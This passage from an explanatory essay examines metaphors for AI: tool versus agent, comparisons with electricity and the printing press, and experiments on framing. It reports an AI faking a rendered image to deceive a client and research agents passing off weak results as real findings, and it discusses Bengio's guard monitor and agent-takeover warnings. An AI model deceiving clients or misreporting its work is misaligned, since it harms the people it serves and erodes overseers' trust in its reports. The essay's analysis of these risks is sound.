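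**"Whoever uses it is responsible."** People are responsible for what an AI system does, but often not the user, or not only the user. In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a redesigned bathroom with realistic pictures of the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A client could discover this only by opening the model in the right software. It would be unfair to blame a client who was deceived, when OpenAI trained the system and somebody else may have sold the service. Legal liability raises further questions, but morally, calling AI a tool is useful as a reminder that everyone who made and deployed the system bears responsibility, though a company can misuse the word to blame the customer.

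### Harari's knife

In a talk at Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari called AI an agent and "not just another tool". He said that you decide whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, but AI is a knife that can make that decision by itself. He also compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom the British king Vortigern is said to have invited to fight his enemies, and who took over the country after they won.

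Harari is right that an agent chooses many of its own steps, and the attack in July came six months after his talk. He exaggerates when he says that AI can "learn and change by itself". In most current products, the model doesn't change after its developers finish training it. It can save notes and use them later. This is a more limited kind of learning, but it was enough for the July agents to pass on what they had discovered.

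Margaryan was responding to an earlier version of this claim that Harari made on *The Daily Show*. One objection is that talk of AI agents takes agency away from ordinary people and seems to give it to machines, but actually gives it to the people who design and control those machines. If we accept that the knife decided to commit murder, its manufacturer can say that the murder was the knife's decision.

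But Harari's claim that AI is an agent doesn't excuse the companies that release it. A person who breeds an aggressive dog and lets it loose in a park is to blame because the dog can act by itself. The same is true of a company that releases an AI agent, and the company is more to blame if it knew the agent might ignore its instructions.

The objection is stronger against another of Harari's images. At Davos he described AI systems as millions of immigrants who will arrive at the speed of light, take jobs and perhaps remain loyal to a foreign company or government. But immigrants decide to move, while companies build AI systems and other companies and governments choose to buy them. Someone who thinks of AI as immigration will look for a solution at the border instead of at the companies responsible. The comparison also invites hostility toward human immigrants, who have done nothing to deserve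 it.

### Could we keep AI a tool?

Apart from the question of whether existing systems are tools, there is an older debate about whether developers could avoid the danger by building only tools. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the organization now called MIRI for neglecting this possibility. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it with some alternatives, but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it.

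In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given some data. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool explains it to a person. A paperclip tool might produce a plan for its owner to seize the world's steel mills, but it would only display the plan on a screen, and the factory manager would reject it and ask for another.

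This safeguard depends on the manager understanding the plan. If the tool is far more capable than its owner, the plan may have a hundred thousand steps, each of which looks reasonable. A manager who has approved 500 good plans will probably approve the next one without reading it, at which point the tool is effectively acting as an agent.

The essayist Gwern Branwen raised a different problem in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which is that competition favors agents over tools. A trading firm that waits for a person to approve every trade will lose money to one that doesn't. Despite the title, the argument doesn't require the software to want anything. Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools, since they can choose which data to look at, which experiment to try and how long to think about a problem.

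The years since have mostly proved Gwern right. Driverless cars now follow the routes that Karnofsky left to a human driver, and AI companies have turned their chatbots into agents. The Remote Labor Index also supports the argument about intelligence. The agents it tested did better work when they could act by opening their own files, looking at the result and trying again. But the pressure to turn tools into agents isn't equally strong everywhere. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very valuable to biologists even though it only makes predictions.

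Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is the best-known current attempt to build a powerful tool. He and his colleagues proposed it in February 2025, and that June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be true. Karnofsky's tool only stops short of acting, but Bengio also wants to change the training so that the system never learns to please or imitate people and has less opportunity to pick up goals from them.

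He doesn't expect everyone else to give up agents, so he suggests using the Scientist AI to guard them. Before an agent acts, the guard would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and block it if the probability is above a set limit. Choosing the limit is difficult. If it is 1 in 10,000 and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each just under the limit, the chance of serious harm on any given day is almost 10 percent, assuming the risks are independent. The guard would have to judge whole plans as well as single actions, and it would need to understand them about as well as the agent does.

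This proposal partly answers Gwern, because a company could keep its profitable agents and add the guard. But there would still be pressure to turn the guard itself into an agent. Anyone with access to an honest system that predicts the consequences of actions could ask it which action would make the most money, have another program carry out the answer, and ask again. A programmer could set up this loop in an afternoon, and much the same loop turned chatbots into agents.

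## Is AI like electricity or the printing press?

Around 2017 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, popularized the phrase "AI is the new electricity". Ng meant that AI would change almost every industry, as electricity had a century earlier. The phrase was not about AI's safety. Ng separately likened worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

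Other people use history to calm an audience or to argue against regulation. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said it could be "a printing press moment". A few weeks later, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic. In February 2025, JD Vance told a summit in Paris that AI could bring a new industrial revolution on a par with the steam engine, unless regulators got in the way. In September 2026, the columnist George Pitcher complained of "undue AI alarmism" in *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026), a piece about the many apocalyptic warnings in the history of technology.

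Some optimists argue for AI without relying on history. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, Revell (2026) reports that Altman argued in October of that year that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them. A critic can ask how Altman weighed the two. People who argue from history skip this comparison because they assume AI will turn out as earlier technologies did.

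### The argument in three steps

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. Earlier general-purpose technologies alarmed people, and society absorbed them.
3. Society will therefore absorb AI.

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across the economy and improve through the inventions they build on it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, cite four criteria: plenty of room for improvement, a broad range of uses, a place in many products and processes, and a strong tendency to make other technologies more valuable. Language models meet all four. Emily Bender repeats in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) her complaint that "AI" is not one technology. Her criticism of the slogan is fair, but the argument works equally well for language models alone.

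A bigger problem is that none of the four criteria concerns danger. Economists' lists of general-purpose technologies include waterwheels, lasers and the factory system, and David and Wright worry that history may not have been long enough for so many revolutions. We can learn something about how AI may spread from knowing that it belongs on the list, but very little about what it may do to people.

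The second step depends on the word "absorbed", which leaves out how long the process took and how many people it hurt.

### Why did factories wait 40 years?

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used the electric dynamo to explain why computers had not yet made the economy much more productive. Generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to an account of David's work by HNN, a history news site.

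Total factor productivity measures how much a factory produces from a given amount of labor and capital. David and Wright report that in American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, or less than 35 percent in total. It then rose by about 76 percent between 1919 and 1929.

The delay was mainly due to the layout of factories built for steam. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to every machine, so owners stacked several floors around the engine. When they first bought electric motors, many used them to turn sections of the old shafting. The large savings came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up light, single-story buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and rewire one department without stopping the others. But few owners wanted to scrap a working factory. Around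 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80 percent of the power for driving machinery, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors supplied about 78 percent by 1929, 45 years after factories first used them.

Economic changes also helped electricity. Power became much cheaper after 1914, and the end of mass immigration from Europe made labor more expensive. By the 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so factory owners had a strong reason to use their workers' time better. Steam was also slow to produce gains. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, more than 50 years after James Watt's improved engine.

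This history gives good evidence to people who expect AI to change the economy slowly, but it covers only the benefits of technology. Electricity was killing people in the street 30 years before it transformed factories, so a technology can be dangerous before it brings large economic benefits.

### Who made electricity safe?

By the end of 1887, Manhattan's telephone, telegraph and alarm wires hung among lighting cables that carried up to 6,000 volts. The insulation was poor, and defunct companies had abandoned about a third of the wires. On April 15, 1888, a broken telegraph line carrying current from a lighting cable killed a 15-year-old boy. The cable belonged to the United States Illuminating Company, which fought in court that year against moving its wires underground and claimed they were perfectly safe. A clerk and a lineman died within weeks. Chicago and several European cities already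 made companies bury their cables.

Thomas Edison was among those who raised the alarm, and he had a commercial interest in doing so because he sold direct current. His rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which was cheaper to send over long distances. Edison lent laboratory space to Harold Brown, an engineer who killed dogs with alternating current in front of audiences. Brown demanded a 300-volt limit, which would have made alternating current almost useless for transmission. The wires were killing people, even though Brown's remedy was bad and Edison's motives were mixed.

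Pitcher suspects that AI executives issue scary warnings to attract attention and investment. Some may, but Edison's case shows that a self-interested warning can still be about a real danger.

The United States got a National Electrical Code in 1897, nine years after the New York deaths. A private association now publishes it, states and cities adopt it, and local inspectors enforce it. People adapted to electricity by taking the alarm seriously, so its history is a poor reason to ignore the alarm about AI. They could also learn by trial and error, because a bad wire might kill one person or burn down a building but could never kill everyone.

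### What did printing do to the cities that had it?

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) compared cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not, and found that the printing cities grew 60 percent faster over the next century. VoxEU's summary of the research, *Information technology and economic change*, puts the advantage at 21 percentage points, when the average city grew by 30 percent.

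Dittmar gives two reasons to doubt that printers simply chose cities that were about to boom. First, the printing cities had grown no faster than the others in the century before 1500. Second, only a few men in Mainz knew how to print at first, and the technique spread outward from there. A city's distance from Mainz therefore affected its chances of getting a press early, but was unrelated to how fast it had been growing. When Dittmar used distance to isolate the effect of printing, it was still very large.

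Presses helped cities partly because merchants learned to calculate from printed books. Printers produced hundreds of textbooks and manuals on interest, exchange rates and bookkeeping, starting with an arithmetic book from Treviso in 1478. Living near a press was an advantage because books were expensive to move. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Ports gained most, while inland cities gained only modestly, and their gain could have been due to chance.

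However, economists have found no sign that printing raised productivity in Europe as a whole. The printing cities' lead also shrank, from 20 percentage points in 1600 to 7 in 1800, in a comparison that doesn't adjust for other differences between cities. In Germany, where printing began, the cities with early presses grew more slowly than the others over those three centuries.

Dittmar connects this to religious war. The Thirty Years War (1618–1648) emptied flourishing German cities, and fighting between Catholics and Protestants also held back the Netherlands. Leiden, home of the Elsevier publishing house, lost a third of its people after a Spanish siege in the 1570s. Dittmar sees these wars as connected to printing, because print was critical to the spread of the Reformation. By helping to spread the conflict, print may have canceled out some of its own economic benefits.

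It is harder to say how much of the Reformation was due to printing. In one analysis, the economist Jared Rubin (2015) found that cities with an early press were 8.8 percentage points more likely to become Protestant. Another of his estimates, which uses distance from Mainz much as Dittmar does, is 52 points. Both are positive, but they differ too much for anyone to be confident about the size of the effect.

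Printing also spread instructions for persecution. In 1487 the Dominican friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for magistrates on how to find, interrogate and convict witches. Printers had issued 14 editions by 1520. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries without hunting them on a large scale, but records from 553 Central European cities show that trials spread after such manuals appeared in print and after neighboring cities held trials of their own. Between 1450 and 1750, courts across Europe prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. Bad harvests, weak governments and religious rivalry also contributed to the trials.

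The authorities responded to printing with censorship. The Pope issued an Index of Prohibited Books in 1559, and the Catholic Church did not abolish it until 1966.

People who laugh at old alarms about printing often mention Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot who complained in 1492 that printed paper would not last as long as parchment and that monks would grow lazy if they stopped copying. He later had the complaint printed. Trithemius was mostly wrong, but nobody at the time foresaw the wars or witch trials that printing contributed to. A technology can do enormous harm that no one predicted, even if the early alarms about it were silly.

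Almost everyone now agrees that printing was worth the disruption it caused. But in 1640, nearly two centuries after Gutenberg, a German looking at a city ruined by the Thirty Years' War might have disagreed.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best modern defense of the comparison is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, and it quickly became influential. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They don't claim that everything will be fine, but they argue that AI will spread through society as those technologies did, with people and institutions in control, and that it is not like a new species.

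Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages of AI progress that people treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. People then adopt the products, and organizations change the way they work. Each stage takes time, and the last is the slowest, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the major economic and social effects to take decades. A better model speeds up only the first stage, much as a better motor did little for a factory still full of belts and shafts.

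They favor policies that build resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from accidents and misuse. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control, and argue that these would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They present their forecast as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. That leaves open how bad the less likely outcomes are, which is what people worried about extinction most want to know.

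The essay's title is better known than its argument. The publisher O'Reilly ran an article praising the essay for showing that AI is "far from unprecedented". A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, predicts that the title will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor have had to explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, which is the first point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025).

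They updated their position with Rishi Bommasani on November 10, 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think slowing the technology is the main way to stay safe. People who want to protect existing professions and rules score low on the first and high on the second. The three researchers place themselves high on both.

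Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. One camp expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. The other replies that clinical trials take years, however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but ask how to make them faster and more efficient. The trial system is like the old multistory factory, which limited what electricity could do until somebody redesigned it.

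The update is less reassuring than the 2025 title. It predicts that AI will keep improving quickly, says that institutions need serious reform, and treats the automation of AI research as a possibility to test. Citing "normal technology" as a reason to do nothing misrepresents this position.

### What electricity never did

Electricity goes where the wires lead, and a press prints whatever somebody sets in type. Kramer had to write his manual himself, but a language model can write one, and an agent can act on it. Yuval Noah Harari makes this point when he compares AI to a knife that decides what to cut. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), from CRUX, a project that includes Kapoor and Narayanan, provides some evidence. It reports that an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in only once, when the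 agent lost track of where it had stored some login details.

A related objection concerns jobs. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asks in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* what work will be left for people when machines replace brains too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. That could happen, but it requires people to remain good at supervising systems that work faster than they do, a kind of supervision that dynamos did not need.

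Others accept the slow timetable but deny that it proves much. *AI is Not Normal Technology* by oliviahelens, a response to the 2025 essay, grants that the labor market may change slowly but calls this the wrong question. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* makes the same case, arguing that gradual effects don't imply that AI is like past technologies. This objection is right that a slow start could lead to many outcomes, though a slow start does give people more time to notice which one is coming.

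### How much does past survival prove?

Suppose 20 general-purpose technologies have come along and none has destroyed humanity. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* trials without a disaster,

chance of disaster on the next trial = 1 / (*n* + 2)

For 20 technologies, that is 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent. It would be absurd to conclude that electricity had a 4.5 percent chance of killing everyone, because we know how electricity works. The record of earlier inventions adds almost nothing to that judgment. The argument about AI also has to be about how the systems work. The record is biased as well, because if an earlier technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to count it. Lists of harmless inventions also tend to omit nuclear weapons, which few people think were a false alarm.

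People who expect a machine to escape human control and kill everyone also have no past case to point to, so they must defend their account of how it would happen. The history of failed predictions is a good reason to ask them for details, but not to dismiss them before they answer.

### What would have to be true?

The comparison is reassuring only if AI spreads slowly enough for people to adjust. AI seems to have spread quickly by number of users, but people use it for little of their work. Electricity took more than 40 years to reach half of American homes. Narayanan reports in his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that 40 percent of American adults already used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time on those tasks, productivity would rise by less than 1 percent.

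Those figures are from before capable agents became common, so the share of hours is probably higher now. The headline number also makes AI's spread look a little more impressive than it was, because chatbots reached people through phones and internet connections that had taken decades to build. But the next model can use the same connections on the day it comes out, so this is no reason to worry less about speed.

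For the comparison with electricity to hold, the gains from AI would also have to depend on people reorganizing their work, as the gains from electricity did in the 1920s. So far this looks roughly right. In October 2026 *Fortune* published a commentary titled *The AI payoff is real. The timeline is the problem* (Henriques, 2026), and the same could have been said of electric motors in 1900. But AI can now do about four in ten Remote Labor Index projects at least as well as a freelancer, and a client who buys a finished project doesn't have to reorganize anything. If agents can take over whole jobs, or plan the reorganization, which a motor could not do, the need to reorganize may not delay the gains from AI for as long as it delayed those from electricity.

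The most important condition is that people remain necessary for improving AI. Electricity and the printing press helped engineers and scholars by providing better lighting and cheaper books, but neither invention could design its successor. AI companies say their systems have begun to do this. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

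In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how far this goes. They found two research teams with unpublished papers and gave an AI agent each paper's main question, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and computers for experiments. They asked it to write a paper on each question good enough for a leading conference. The research teams, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers.

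The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second model, tried on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

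This is useful evidence that research takes judgment as well as engineering, but the study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, also have a public position that the result supports. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November only partly fits this pattern, because a computer could check the proof but finding it took a great deal of invention, much of it from Claude. AI research also includes many checkable tasks, such as making a model train faster, and agents have already beaten human experts at some of them. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary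 on the 2025 essay, asks whether developers can build human-level AI in the laboratory or whether it has to learn from use in the outside world. If the laboratory is enough, slow adoption will do little to slow AI's development.

Finally, accidents would have to stay small enough to learn from, as they did with electricity. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was one such accident. It killed nobody and gave companies a reason to improve their security. But electricity's dangers changed little between the New York deaths of 1888 and the safety code of 1897, whereas AI systems improve every few months. Choe reports in *Sounding an AI Alarm* that in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Amodei may be wrong, and like Edison he has a business to protect. If he is right, there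 won't be nine years to write a safety code for AI, as there were for electricity.

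## Do images and metaphors change what people think about AI?

People who compare AI to the printing press, or to a demon, hope the comparison will change how others see it. To test whether it does, researchers give two groups the same facts in different words and ask them the same questions. Psychologists call a difference in the answers a framing effect. The best-known experiment on metaphorical framing is about crime, and the arguments over it help explain the newer and smaller body of research on AI.

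### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighborhood, and the others read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighborhood. Both versions had the same statistics, including a rise from 330 murders in 2004 to more than 500 in 2007. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

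The two psychologists had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. They wanted to hunt the beast and cage or kill it, but to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. Many students applied the same ideas to crime. Of those whose report called crime a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of those whose report called it a virus. The rest proposed reforms such as better schools and less poverty. When asked to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 15 students chose the metaphor. Most chose the statistics, which were the same for everyone.

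Later experiments in the series tested how this happened. Changing a single word in the opening sentence was enough to produce a gap of 71 to 54 percent. The gap disappeared when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report with no metaphor in it, so the word had to describe the crime itself. The metaphor's position also mattered. People who read "beast" in the first sentence were more likely than the virus group to want to investigate the police and prisons, but those who read it in the last sentence were not. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers use a metaphor to interpret whatever comes after it. If that is also true of pictures, the robot at the top of an article could influence readers more than a demon in its final paragraph.

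### Did the effect hold up?

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) doubted that a single word could change people's views on crime policy so much. The rest of the crime report described a city whose "defense systems have weakened" and which needed to regain its strength, so these metaphors could also have influenced readers. They wrote versions without these phrases and added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". In two of their four experiments, they also asked participants about crime policy before showing them the report.

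They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments, which had 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. People did favour enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that a person's top two policies were both forms of enforcement, the Dutch average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and the American average from 0.75 to 1.15. Similarly, an article about AI going wrong might worry people about equally with or without a monster in it.

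Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, attributing the result to how one of the five policies was classified. Researchers had counted neighborhood watch programs as enforcement, but the public had come to see them more as reform. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, the programs' average rating fell from 59 in 2011 to 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighborhood watch as reform and combined the relevant part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own. They found a small effect, with 34.0 percent of the beast group choosing enforcement, compared with 29.6 percent of the virus group.

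Recounting is reasonable given the new ratings, but under the old count, the combined results showed the virus group favoring enforcement more than the beast group did, the opposite of the expected effect. A separate experiment is more convincing because it left out neighborhood watch, so participants chose only between police patrols and school reform. In that experiment, 61.0 percent of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of the virus group.

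| Experiment | People counted | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several phrases changed | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word changed | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2014, largest test by Steen and colleagues | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The gap within each row matters more than the level, because participants in 2011 wrote their own suggestions and later participants picked from a list. In 2011 the psychologists reported that a metaphor could divide people more than their political party did. In the 2015 test, the metaphor made a difference of about 8 percentage points, but Republicans and Democrats were 22 points apart.

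An effect that small is easy to miss. An experiment needs about 660 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between 61.0 and 53.4 percent, and the 2015 test had about 260. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016), with 115 participants, found the effect only after leaving out the quarter of the answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When the researchers counted those answers the way the original study did, the difference could have been due to chance.

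*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 studies of political metaphors with 34,783 participants. On average, metaphors shifted people's beliefs and attitudes compared with plain descriptions. The shift was larger when the whole message followed a metaphorical idea, such as an election as a race, than when only individual words were metaphorical. So the effect found in the crime experiment was probably in the right direction but too large.

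This result could mean that Skynet has more influence than a single word like "beast", because it reminds people of a whole plot. Experiments may also use milder metaphors than the public encounters. According to *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, the metaphors that scholars collect from real political language are typically more negative and more extreme than those in experiments. Comparing AI to a demon might therefore have a stronger effect than comparing it to a virus, or it might be so extreme that people dismiss it.

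### What do people say AI is like?

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people for their own metaphors for AI, whereas in an experiment the researcher supplies the metaphor. Between May 2023 and August 2024, with a few months missing, they recruited 12,933 Americans and asked each to complete the sentence "AI is like" and explain why. They got 11,790 usable answers, after removing 276 that looked as if ChatGPT had written them. They used software to group the answers by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20. The table shows some of these.

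| Metaphor | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Genie | 4% | No clear change |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

Neither the paperclip maximizer nor the shoggoth is among the 20 groups, though either could appear in the tenth of answers that fit none of them. Both are famous among people who argue about AI risk, but apparently not among Americans in general.

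Some participants used images that also appear in the AI risk debate, but they often meant something else by them. Some people in the robot group mentioned the Terminator. The genie group also includes wizards and fortune-tellers, and most people in it were describing abilities that seemed magical. Few of them seem to have been thinking of a genie who takes wishes literally. Another participant compared AI to a fairy godmother.

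Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each metaphor made AI seem, using a language model to compare how likely "he" or "she" was in the sentence with how likely "it" was. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "teacher" counts as human-like. By this measure, human-like metaphors became 34 percent more common over the period. A score for warmth (friendliness and good intentions) rose 41 percent, and a score for competence fell 8 percent.

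The warmth score is crude. The software scored "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as positive, and an answer describing a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave as negative. It presumably made the same kinds of mistake every month, so the upward trend is more believable than the score of any single answer. The growing number of answers comparing AI to a teacher, friend or assistant also suggests that people were thinking of AI in more human terms.

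People who gave warmer metaphors, or ones that made AI sound more competent, tended to trust it more. "Brain" and "god" went with higher trust and "thief" with lower trust. The researchers point out that this doesn't show the metaphors affected anyone's trust. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot will probably think of a friendly comparison, and an illustrator who believes an AI company copied her work may well call AI a thief. The link is also fairly weak. Age, gender, race and how much people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, and the metaphors and their scores added 9 percentage points.

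We can't infer much about a person's attitude toward AI from their choice of image alone. For example, women and non-binary people compared AI to a genie more often than men did, and women trusted AI less than men did. Non-white participants also compared AI to a genie more often than white participants did, but they trusted AI more.

All these answers are from before September 2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot and few had used an agent. Brigitte Nerlich's 2025 list of metaphors is harsher, but it came from academic papers. Researchers would have to ask a new sample the same question to learn whether the public has changed its mind too.

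### Does it matter if we say that AI "thinks"?

Many critics want writers to stop describing AI in human terms because they believe it misleads people. Freire and colleagues, for example, write that our descriptions influence how people understand these systems and what roles we allow them in society. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that critics had mostly assumed this effect without testing it.

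Between January and May 2026, researchers asked Americans about AI before and after giving them three articles to read. The articles were neutral explainers about either language models or recommendation systems, which choose the videos and products people see online. The researchers edited each article into two versions. In one, they wrote that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

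The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. The researchers calculated 13 measures from the answers and compared the 366 people who had read the human-like wording with the 352 who had read the plain wording. The evidence favored little or no difference on 12 of the measures, including loss of control. The result was inconclusive for the remaining measure, whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

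The evidence against an effect is weaker for language models alone. Seven measures favored no difference, five were inconclusive, and the one about teachers slightly favored an effect. But two earlier studies cited by Hou and colleagues also found that human-like or trust-related wording made no overall difference to how people judged AI products.

These results are evidence against the idea that the public will see AI differently once journalists replace "the model learns" with "the algorithm performs calculations". Journalists may still have good reasons to prefer the plainer phrase, such as accuracy. But the participants had heard for years that AI thinks and learns, and reading seven or eight pages without those words may not be enough to undo that. The researchers also changed the words while keeping the content the same, and that kind of framing had the weaker effect in the pooled political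 studies.

### Do warnings about AI change minds?

The 97 people in a fifth group of the same experiment read the "Doomsday" packet, a set of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One excerpt warns that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons and that time is running out.

These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results would be if people's views had shifted than if they hadn't, was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Views on who is to blame for harm and on whether AI will replace workers hardly changed. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the question closest to the debate over AI risk.

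The result about society is the most reliable because participants answered the same question both times. For safety testing and loss of control, the researchers asked different questions before and after to avoid repetition. If the later questions about testing were harder to answer confidently, people would have seemed to lose confidence without changing their minds. The change in questions could also have hidden a real shift on loss of control. The researchers also had no comparison group that read something calmer. In the crime experiments, just reading about crime moved people toward enforcement, so a calmer article about AI might have caused part of the shift.

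The Doomsday readers also used more human-like language when they described a conversation with a chatbot afterward. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor is only 2.7, slightly smaller than one they call weak evidence elsewhere.

Many people see only the headlines about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested headlines on 10,800 participants in all. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its benefits or the harms it already causes, such as bias. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them much more. This is the best evidence so far that a brief warning can raise concern about the worst outcomes.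 The researchers published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterward.

AI experts seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and gave each a short passage chosen at random from four. The passages included a vivid scenario of the near future by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an excerpt from an essay by computer scientist Stuart Russell, and an ordinary *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. Their concern about AI risk rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance, and the vivid scenario raised concern no more than the *Wired* article did.

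This is weak evidence that vivid writing fails with experts. Only 87 of them reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a very large difference. About nine in ten people who received the survey never answered it. The experts also rated Russell's passage the most convincing. His essay compares a badly instructed AI to a genie, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, but Field didn't test a version without those stories, so we can't tell whether they helped.

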